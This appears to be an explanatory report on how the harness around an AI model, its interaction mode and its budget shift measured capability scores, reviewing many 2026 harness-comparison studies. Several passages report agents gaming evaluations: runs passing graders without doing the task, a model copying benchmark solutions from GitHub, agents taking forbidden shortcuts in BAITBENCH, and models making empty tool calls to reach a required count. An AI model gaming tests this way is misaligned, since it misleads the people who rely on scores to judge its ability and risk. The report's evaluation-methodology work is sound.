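# How Scaffolding and Interaction Mode Change Measured AI Capability

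## What a capability score measures

A capability score measures how well an AI model does on a set of tasks. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and companies and governments use them to judge whether a model could be dangerous, for instance by helping someone break into a network or make a pathogen. A published score is usually labeled with the model's name and little else. Yet the same model can answer questions in a chat window, work beside a person, or run alone for hours inside software that gives it tools and memory, and it can do well in one setting and badly in another. Changing only the software around a model has changed scores by anywhere from zero to tens of percentage points.

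### The model and the software around it

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of writing, that takes in text and produces text in reply. It handles text as tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. A tool call is model output in an agreed format that requests an action from other software, such as running a command or searching the web. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for grading the results. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark, consists of bug reports from public Python projects. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking any that worked before.

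A model by itself maps one text to another. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes this as y = LM(c), where c is the context and y is the output. A model needs a harness to open a file, run a test or try again after an error. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tools, handles retries and determines when to stop. A model and a harness together make an agent. In Anthropic's coding product, for example, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the harness.

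Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, walks through the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its core is a loop:

1. The harness builds the context. It joins standing instructions, a description of each available tool, facts about the machine (the current folder, what the agent may write to) and the user's request.
2. It calls the model with that context.
3. It reads the output, which contains either a tool call or a final message.
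4. If there is a tool call, the harness runs the tool.
5. It appends the call and its result to the context and returns to step 2.
6. When the output is a message with no tool call, the loop stops and control goes back to the user.

One request can trigger hundreds of tool calls, and the context grows with each one. Before the context overflows, the harness compacts it by replacing the long record with a shorter one. The harness for the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) runs a similar loop and checks for overflow after every tool result.

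Compaction matters because a model carries nothing over from one call to the next. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. At step t, the agent's state s(t) consists of everything in its context and stored memory. The model receives only c(s(t)), the part of the state that the harness selects, and returns an action. The harness carries out the action, filters the result, and updates the state to s(t+1). So if a harness cuts an error message in half, or drops a file that the model read an hour earlier, the agent may fail in a way that looks just like a model failure.

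Harnesses differ in more than compaction. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness's work into six parts: turning raw signals such as screenshots or logs into usable input, managing context, running the loop, executing actions, storing state, and verifying results. Developers also revise harnesses far more often than they retrain models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update can change which tools are available or how the loop ends while the model stays the same. A product tested in March and again in June may therefore be two different agents under the same name.

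(The word has an older use in software testing, and some of it survives. An "evaluation harness" is the separate machinery that hands out a benchmark's tasks, records the runs and grades them.)

The budget is the number of tokens and attempts, and the amount of time and machine resources, that the model may use on a task. Guo and colleagues count budget control as one of the harness's jobs, and the code for it is usually in the harness. The budget should still have its own symbol because a tester can double the token limit without changing anything else. The number of attempts can greatly affect the score. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p = 0.75 and three attempts, these are about 98% and 42%. Both are legitimate scores, but the first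 suits work where someone can recognise a good answer among several, while the second suits a service that has to be right every time.

### One fault, three ways of working

An interaction mode is a way of dividing work between a person and a model. Suppose a web application lets anyone log in by leaving the password field empty, and a programmer has to fix the flaw.

In chat mode, the programmer describes the fault in a chat window and pastes in the login function. The model returns an explanation and a corrected function. The programmer copies the function into the project and runs the tests, one of which now fails because the mobile login page sends no password field. The programmer pastes the error message into the chat, and the model writes a second version. The programmer is doing most of the harness's loop by hand, choosing what goes into the context, running the code, reporting the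 result and deciding when to stop. If the faulty line is in a file the programmer has not pasted, the model cannot read it.

In paired mode, the programmer and the model work in the same editor at the same time. The harness supplies the open files, and the model proposes a change of a few lines. The programmer rejects it and explains that the check belongs in the validation code that all login pages share. The model's next proposal puts it there. The programmer accepts the change, renames a variable, runs the tests and asks for a new test to cover the missing field. A mistake lasts a minute or so before the programmer notices it, but the programmer has to keep watching.

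In autonomous mode, the programmer types one instruction and turns to other work. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* lists the steps that might follow: the agent reads several files, runs the existing tests to find failures, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes an error that an automatic style checker flagged, tests once more and produces a final version. The programmer comes back to a finished change and a short message, reads both, and accepts the work or returns it. If the model settled on the wrong function in the first few minutes, all its later work builds on that mistake.

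The modes differ in active human time, the time a person spends attending to the task. In chat and paired modes, this is nearly the whole duration of the work. In autonomous mode, it may be only five minutes at the start and five at the end of an hour-long run. Measuring only total task time would miss this difference.

Mode and harness are separate, though each constrains the other. Codex can ask for permission before it runs a command or run it without asking, depending on its settings, so one harness can serve both paired and autonomous work. Sessions also move between modes, as when an agent works alone for ten minutes and then asks a question. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (Ibrahim, Huang et al., 2024) uses a finer scheme. Its "assistance", "collaboration" and "direction" correspond roughly to chat, paired and autonomous work, and it adds cases such as only reading a model's output,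 which matters for studies of persuasion.

### Scores, effects and gaps

Let S(m, h, b) be the share of a benchmark's tasks that model m solves in harness h with budget b. The benchmark itself stays fixed throughout. The harness effect is then

S(m, h₁, b) − S(m, h₂, b),

the change in score when a tester swaps one harness for another and leaves the model and budget alone. If a model solves 62 of 100 tasks in the first harness and 50 in the second, the effect is 12 percentage points.

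The effect in the formula is specific to one model, and another model may gain more from the same change of harness or do worse. This is more likely because some developers reportedly tune their models for a particular harness during training. Holding the budget b constant is also hard, because harnesses differ in how many tokens they use on a task. Two runs with the same step limit may have very different token limits, so a comparison "at equal budget" means little unless the tester states the unit.

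Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. The elicitation gap is what remains undone:

elicitation gap = highest reachable S − measured S.

"Reachable" needs a ceiling on the budget, since with unlimited attempts and an automatic grader even blind guessing would solve some tasks. Even with a ceiling, testers can only establish a lower bound on the reachable score. If one team records 40% and another later gets 55% from the same model on the same tasks, within the same ceiling, the first team's gap was at least 15 points. It may have been larger, which is why a low score is weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability.

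The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tries to narrow the gap before it measures anything. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, so that they don't fit the harness to the tasks they grade. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether any run passed the grader without doing the task. These false passes raise the score, and more elicitation doesn't correct them.

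### Time horizon

A benchmark percentage means little to anyone who does not know the tasks. METR introduced an alternative, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It converts success rates into human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long skilled people take.

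To compute it, METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where no reliable times exist, it uses estimates. It then fits a curve for each model, giving the probability of success on a task that takes people time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − β ln t)).

Here α sets the general level of ability and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which P(t) = 1/2, or t = e^(α/β). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/β). If β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

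A four-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. The people METR times come to each task without background, as a new hire or a freelancer would, so four hours of their work is not equivalent to four hours of an experienced employee's. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

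Like S, a horizon depends on h and b. It also depends on the choice of tasks. METR had warned that its suite could not give reliable figures above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

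### What the model can do, and what people can do with it

S and the time horizon both describe a model working without a person. Uplift describes people. For a given mode,

uplift = mean result of people with the model in that mode − mean result of people without it.

An uplift trial estimates uplift by assigning people, or tasks, to AI access or none and comparing the results, which may be tasks finished, a quality grade or hours spent (where a negative difference is an improvement). People in the group without AI normally keep whatever else they would use, such as a search engine, so uplift measures what the model adds to existing resources. Uplift also depends on who the people are, since someone who would have fixed the login fault in ten minutes without AI has little to gain except time.

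The model-alone baseline, S, is the model's score on the same tasks with no person involved, and the same S is compatible with very different uplifts. Suppose the model alone solves 60 of 100 tasks, so S is 60%, and people alone solve 50. Each person then chooses, on each task, between their own answer and the model's. If the two sets of solved tasks overlap as little as possible, they share 10 tasks, and people who always choose well solve all 100, an uplift of 50 points. With the same overlap, people who choose the wrong answer whenever the two differ solve only 10, which is 40 points worse than having no AI. If the model already solves everything that people solve, perfect choice gets them to 60, an uplift of 10 points.

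Real work can go wrong in more ways than a choice between two answers, since a person may ask the wrong question or carry out good advice badly. But a model that fails a whole task may still supply the one step a person was missing. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore distinguish static evaluations, which grade a model's outputs, from interactive ones, in which people are the test subjects. They suggest that tests with experts can show roughly the upper bound of what a model offers, while tests with ordinary users show how close everyday use comes to that bound.

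Time horizons have the same limitation. METR (2026) notes that, to convert a time horizon into an estimate of how much faster people work, researchers would need to know how long a person spends prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. Benchmark scores don't include these times, which all change with the interaction mode.

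## Experiments that change only the harness

More than a dozen teams have measured harness effects, most of them in 2026. Some found no difference distinguishable from chance, and others found gaps of 28 points or more. Much of this variation comes from which harnesses each team compared and how many times it repeated its runs.

### A pre-registered test on general questions

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant. Answering one can take web browsing, reading an attached file and several steps of reasoning. Starace pre-registered the experiment, which means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting any data. The harnesses were:

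- ReAct, a single loop of model calls and tool calls, much like the one in Codex.
- A planner-actor-rater design, in which the same model plays three roles. The planner splits up the task, the actor carries out each part with tools, and the rater accepts the work or sends it back.
- A planner-then-executor design, in which the model first writes a plan without tools and then starts afresh with the plan in its context.

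Each model had three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. Starace had predicted that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between its best and worst harness at Level 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a gap of 23. At Level 2 the gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Crashed runs counted as wrong | Runs hit by the fault left out |
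|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The two columns differ because of a software fault. Anthropic's web-fetching service sometimes returned an error code that the client software could not read, which crashed the run. This happened mostly to Claude models in the two structured harnesses, and it was the main reason Opus lost about a fifth of its Level 2 runs there. Counting those crashes as wrong answers understates the structured harnesses' advantage. Leaving them out gives Opus 84% with the planner-actor-rater design and 56% with ReAct, which is the 28-point gap. But the harnesses are then scored on slightly different mixes of questions. If the crashes happened on questions that Opus would have got wrong anyway, 28 points is too high.

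The tools also differed. Starace ran ReAct unmodified, with a web browser, while the structured harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. This matters most for Opus, because it did about equally well with both structured harnesses, and nearly all of the gap is between those and ReAct. Gemini allows a cleaner comparison, since it scored 86% at Level 2 with the planner-then-executor design and 75% with planner-actor-rater, using the same tools in both.

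Starace's second prediction, that more capable models would depend less on the harness, failed. With the faulty runs left out, it held for the Claude family at Level 1, where the gaps were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not at Level 2, where they were 26, 22 and 28. Opus's gap at Level 1 may have been small because it answered most of those easier questions in any harness. Starace also turned off extended reasoning for every model to control costs, and the gaps could be different with it on.

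### Coding harnesses with similar scores

Tests of coding harnesses have mostly found smaller gaps. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, where an agent works at a command line to fix bugs, build software or process data. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in a harness called Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The largest gap, 8 points, has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points, so 50 tasks are too few to separate most of these scores.

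Token use, however, differed by a factor of roughly 40. Counting failed attempts too, Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, and the ratio was the same for MiniMax. Some of this gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Goose reports only a single total, and its figures work out at about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that normally resends the conversation with every call. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes.

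Harnesses with similar pass rates also failed in different ways. Goose had no failures that Vats and Golev classed as verification failures, in which the agent finishes but its solution fails the tests. OpenHands had them on 6 of 50 tasks with Qwen and 8 with MiniMax. OpenCode more often ran out of time. For someone who has to check the output, a wrong solution that looks finished is worse than an agent that stops.

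METR measures most of its time horizons with two plain harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe has copies of the model suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, and then carries out only the top-rated action. People had asked whether Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into, would give higher figures. To find out, METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and in a February 2026 note compared the results with its earlier measurements of Opus in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

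METR compared the horizons with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the recorded results and repeats the calculation on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the GPT-5 result leans towards Triframe, METR's own harness.

A small token budget could have caused this, since a limit would affect a product more if it used more tokens. The budget per task was 8 million tokens for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus's results in Claude Code were still improving somewhat near the limit, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

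METR also read through runs and found mistakes in which the agent's behaviour suited a different way of working. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by reporting to a user who was not there and offering, for example, to commit its changes to git. Opus in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited how many times the agent could query a function, Opus wasted most of its queries on a script that did not print the results.

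METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes along, whereas its tasks run with no human input. If so, part of what makes Claude Code useful in paired mode would not appear in an autonomous test. The comparison is limited, though, because METR called its setup of the two products rough and thought that small changes, such as prompting the agent not to give up early, could bring moderate gains. It also used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which it thought might be much better at using Codex. So for these two models, the test makes a very large advantage for the products unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

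*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of a benchmark of long programming tasks, provides a much larger sample. It tested three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in three harnesses. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each run had a 50-minute limit. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6% (a spread of 0.9 points before rounding), and Kimi K3's scores were within 1.7 points of each other. Inkling's scores varied more, with 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode.

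Scores above 95% left GLM and Kimi little room to improve, which would shrink any harness effect. But on the benchmark's 51 hard tasks, GLM solved 43 in one harness and 44 in each of the others, while Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. Across all the runs, the harness accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Most of the rest was variation from one run to the next.

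### How much a rerun changes

The same model in the same harness can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so a gap between two harnesses means little until someone has measured how much scores vary between identical runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this variation for seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted most of the rest.

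On the hard tasks, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. On the larger set, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses had 90% intervals within 5 points of zero. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

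One result shows how a single run can mislead. On the large set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were at first within 0.2 points of each other. When Liu and Han repeated the test, the model scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a statistically significant gap when that run is taken alone. Over both runs, no difference between harnesses remained significant.

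They did find real effects for particular pairs of model and harness. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the large set, apparently because OpenCode did not let it continue answers that hit the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. For one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, while for others the difference was under 10%.

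### Why leaderboard pairs show larger gaps

*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) compares 64 pairs of public leaderboard entries in which the same model attempted the same benchmark in two different harnesses. The median gap between the two scores was 15.6 points, and the largest was 48.

Most of the pairs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, which a team led from Princeton built to test agents on common infrastructure. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. On some benchmarks, the team compared a specialised harness, written for that benchmark, with a generalist one meant to work on many. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computational results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a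 small version of SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues cite very large gaps in HAL results on the small SWE-bench set, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the specialised harness and 34% with the generalist one, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

These differences are real, but they measure something different from the tests of Claude Code and OpenCode, because developers write a specialised harness's tools and instructions with the benchmark in mind. The specialised harness beat the generic one in 34 of the 36 pairs that Donahue could compare. Such a gain may disappear on other work. HAL offers little evidence either way, because 11 of its 13 harnesses were tested on only one benchmark, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). The tuning went too far in one harness for a customer-service benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered that it contained examples from the test itself,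 and they dropped its results.

Selection also widens the gaps, because Donahue took the lowest- and highest-scoring system for each model in the entries from SWE-bench's public records. Even if all the harnesses were equally good, the best and worst of several single runs would differ by luck. Suppose each harness runs once on 50 tasks and any two runs disagree on 13% of tasks, as on Liu and Han's hard set. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √(0.13/50), or about 5 points, and an average size of about 4 points. With five harnesses, the expected gap between best and worst is about 8 points. Chance could therefore account for around half of a typical gap in such a collection, but only a small part of a 48-point gap.

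Budgets are often unequal too. Donahue matched the pairs by model and benchmark, but not by tokens or money. In HAL, the generalist harness cost less than the specialised one in 20 of 24 comparisons, so some of its lower scores may reflect less work per task. But using more tokens doesn't guarantee a better score. Vats and Golev cite a Terminal-Bench result in which Claude Opus 4.5 used 257 million input tokens to reach 52.1% in one harness and 3.9 million to reach 57.8% in another.

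The adapter that connects a harness to a benchmark can also change the score. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.1 in the same harness, OpenClaw, with two versions of the adapter that passes tasks in and collects the finished code. The model scored 19.3% with a bare adapter and 71.2% with a full one, a 52-point gap that would have looked like a difference in ability on a leaderboard. With the bare adapter, 69% of the submitted changes could not be applied to the project.

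Several of these problems affect a pair of scores that Zhang and colleagues use as a leading example. On the original SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the standard harness of the SEAL leaderboard and 55.4% in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues took both scores from a page by Morph, a vendor of coding tools, not from reports by the people who ran the tests. They give no token budgets or repeat runs for the pair. The benchmark also had faults at the time. Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, and describe a frontier model that copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. Only 237 of those tasks remained solved once they blocked GitHub. A harness with open web access could therefore raise a score without the model writing better code. It is unclear whether this happened with Opus 4.5, so the 9.5-point difference is weak evidence about Claude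 Code itself.

The most puzzling leaderboard result is also for Opus 4.5, which scored 42.2% on CORE-Bench Hard in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own harness, and 77.8% in Claude Code, according to Donahue's figures. A gap of nearly 36 points over 45 tasks is too large to be luck, yet METR saw no gain from Claude Code with the same model. The most likely explanation is that the two comparisons used different baseline harnesses. CORE-Agent dates from 2024, well before Opus 4.5, and may have been a poor match for it, while METR compared Claude Code with a plain loop it had found to work well with Opus.

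### A ranking that reverses

The choice of harness can change how models rank, because some models gain more from a better harness than others. Liu and Han's data contain a clear case of this with HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Both models attempted the 45 hard tasks twice in each harness, and the table gives the number solved in each run.

| Harness | HY4-Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Average lead |
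|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 26, 24 | 21, 20 | HY4-Preview by 10 points |
| Claude Code | 23, 24 | 24, 23 | None |
| OpenCode | 21, 24 | 27, 27 | DeepSeek by 10 points |

A leaderboard's ranking of HY4-Preview and DeepSeek would depend on its harness. HY4-Preview leads about 56% to 46% in mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek leads 60% to 50% in OpenCode, and the two tie in Claude Code.

The ranking reverses because moving from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode raises DeepSeek's average by 14.4 points and lowers HY4-Preview's by 5.6. This shifts the gap between the models by 20 points, a change statisticians call an interaction. A ranking reverses whenever the interaction favours the trailing model and is larger than the leader's original lead, which was 10 points here.

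HY4-Preview led in both runs with mini-SWE-agent and DeepSeek led in both with OpenCode, which makes a fluke less likely. The reversal could still be due to chance, because seven models and three harnesses give 63 ways to compare two models across two harnesses, and a search through that many will find some reversals by chance. The effect may also be specific to hard tasks, since DeepSeek's scores in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

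Models with similar scores can easily change rank when the harness changes. Zhang and colleagues tested three such models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each model twice in each of three harnesses. They compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and found that the ranking reversed in six of nine comparisons. But three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts.

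Larger reversals do occur. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks that involve several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.1 by about 14 points in Claude Code but trailed it by about 8 in Codex. GLM's score stayed within 1 point across four harnesses, while Opus's ranged from 69.8% to 92.3%. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. The best harness for a model can also change with the task. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), a Kimi model in Codex scored below its baseline on a set of coding tasks but above it on another benchmark.

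### When the effect is large and when it is small

Scores differ least between harnesses when capable models work on coding tasks with enough tokens, and the harnesses are well developed and correctly connected to the benchmark. Under those conditions, most careful comparisons have found differences of less than 5 points. A simple loop with a command line often did as well as a full product.

Outside coding, moderate gaps seem more common. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, ran ten models in five harnesses with two sets of tools. The gap between a model's best and worst harness ranged from 3.5 to 15.4 points, with a median of 8.6. Chance inflates any best-to-worst gap. *DeltaScience* (2026), which uses scientific problems, avoids that bias because it compared two particular harnesses. It moved the model HY4 from the CodeBuddy harness to DSH, and the score rose by 11.0 points,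 with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.4. Excluding runs that timed out, the gain was 8.6 points.

The largest gaps usually appear when a harness lacks something the model needs. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office, coding and data tasks. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. The same model did worst in OpenCode on Liu and Han's coding tasks, so a harness that suits a model on one kind of work may hold it back on another.

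Removing features from a harness has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues' simplest harness did not compress the context, retry failed tool calls or check results. Their fullest harness did all three and raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points. Managing the context well can matter even more when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited the window to about 20,000 tokens and changed how the harness shortened old results and responded to stalled work. These changes to the harness raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169.

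Researchers also disagree about whether the harness matters more than the model. Zhang and colleagues found that the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as the model. In *Agents' Last Exam*, by contrast, changing the model moved scores by 16.8 points and changing the harness moved them by only 4.9 to 7.2. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found a range across models 5.2 times as wide as the range across harnesses. The choice of models explains much of the conflict. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked three models with nearly equal scores, which left little room for the model to make a difference, and paired them with harnesses they had designed to differ. *Agents' Last Exam* included twelve models, whose scores ran from 4.3% to 21.1%. Choosing between two leading models is therefore closer to the situation Zhang and colleagues tested, while choosing between a leading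 model and a cheap one is closer to that in *Agents' Last Exam*.

The harness may affect an agent's behavior less than its capability, but the evidence is limited. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents take a forbidden or unintended shortcut when a task offers one. When two models were moved from their developers' harnesses to a shared one, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with about 100 comparisons per model, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

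Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. This matters a lot for safety testing because, if the prediction holds, a poor choice of harness will hide less of what a model can do as models improve. Several results support the prediction. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. Zheng and colleagues found that GLM 5.1 ranged from 62.9% to 73.1% across seven harnesses, while the weaker Qwen 3.6-flash ranged at least from 38.5% to 62.8%. But Donahue's leaderboard pairs show no decline in harness sensitivity as ability increases, and in *PolyWorkBench* the strong Opus 4.8 was far more sensitive than GLM 5.1.

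The choice of measure may account for some of this. Yao and colleagues' main score gives partial credit, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model they tested, varied little between harnesses on it. But when they counted only tasks completed in full, the model's results differed by 9 points between harnesses.

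## What in the harness and the budget moves the score

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ in dozens of ways. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses and counted 43 tools in Claude Code. Mini-SWE-agent has one, the command line, and its core is roughly 100 lines long. The two also handle context, permissions and errors differently, so we can't tell from their scores alone which difference caused a gap. Several teams have therefore built harnesses in which they can change one part and keep the rest fixed.

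### Context management

An agent that reads files and runs tests soon fills its context window with old output. A harness can let the conversation grow until it no longer fits, or it can cut something to make room. Lewis compared these options within a single harness. In the control setting, the model received the whole conversation at every call, and the run ended when the window was full, even if the fix was half written. The other setting added three features:

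- Once the prompt filled half the window, the harness began shortening old tool results. The newest four stayed whole. Older ones kept only their beginning and end, and the permitted length halved each time a result's age doubled. In one run, the model saw 512 characters of a 26,684-character result.
- When the model repeated a failing command, or kept reading without editing anything, the harness told it to change its approach.
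- The harness corrected or blocked a few predictable mistakes, such as a badly formed test command.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attempted the same 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in both settings, with 480 seconds per task. The table gives the number it solved.

| Context window (tokens) | Whole conversation | Managed context |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

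At the widest window, where fewer than 1% of runs ran out of space, the advantage disappears. The added features seem to help by saving space rather than by making the agent better in general. They also helped three other models at the tightest window without retuning. Devstral, for instance, went from solving 22 tasks to solving 53.

The 29 extra tasks are a gain over having no context management at all, though. That is an unusually weak baseline, since products such as Codex compact the context before it overflows. The managed runs also made about twice as many model calls (6,517 against 3,280) because they did not stop early. Lewis switched all three features on together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shortening results from that of the reminders.

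Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, isolated the effect of context management. Using four open-weight models, they compared four ways of managing context against no management, and kept the reminders about stalled work the same throughout. With a window of 32,000 tokens, the managed versions scored 35.7 points higher on average on SWE-bench Verified. The advantage fell to 15.9 points at 64,000 tokens, 5.5 at 96,000 and 2.7 at 128,000. Over the same range, the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed the window fell from 79% to 9%. On Terminal-Bench, the advantage shrank from 9.5 points to 2.8.

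The harness's choice of method mattered much less. Some versions replaced old tool output with a short placeholder, while others had the model summarise its earlier work. One version stored the deleted output and gave the model a tool to retrieve it, but the models rarely used the tool, and this version scored no better than plain deletion. The cheapest method used placeholders first and wrote summaries only if the context was still too long. To check whether context management has distorted a score, a tester can therefore start by counting the runs that hit the limit.

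The reminders about stalled work have had no such test. They do address a real problem. In an example from *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), Qwen 3.7-Plus, running in Claude Code, noted that a dialog box in a network-analysis program was not responding, then retried it for more than 400 steps. A harness that recorded the failure and passed on only the unfinished parts of the task got further, but this is one example, chosen by that harness's developers.

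### Planning, tools and instructions

Fan and colleagues removed two other parts of their harness, one at a time. The planning feature prompted the model to write a plan, let it update the plan and displayed the current version at every call. The file tools let the model read, search and edit files without writing shell commands. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved with a 128,000-token window. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside each model.

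| Model | Full harness | No planning | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 128B | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4 |

The smallest model needed both planning and the file tools. Without planning, 69% of its runs ended before it had edited a file, compared with 28% with planning. Without the file tools, it kept calling tools that no longer existed, which ended two thirds of its Terminal-Bench runs. For the largest Nemotron and for Mistral, planning changed the score by 2 points or less but cut the cost by about 30%.

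Starace's prediction that stronger models depend less on the harness fits the planning results but not the tool results. Without the file tools, Mistral's score fell 23 points on SWE-bench Verified and rose almost 7 on Terminal-Bench. When it had both the file tools and the command line, it used the command line for 72% of its actions on Terminal-Bench but only 40% on SWE-bench, so removing the file tools changed how it worked much more on SWE-bench.

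Such habits come from training and differ between developers. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, built a harness they could adapt to each family of models. GPT models preferred to edit code with patches in a particular format. Line numbers in the file viewer helped most models but confused Grok. An instruction to make at least 50 tool calls encouraged Claude models to check their assumptions, but Gemini and Grok often responded by making empty calls until they reached the number.

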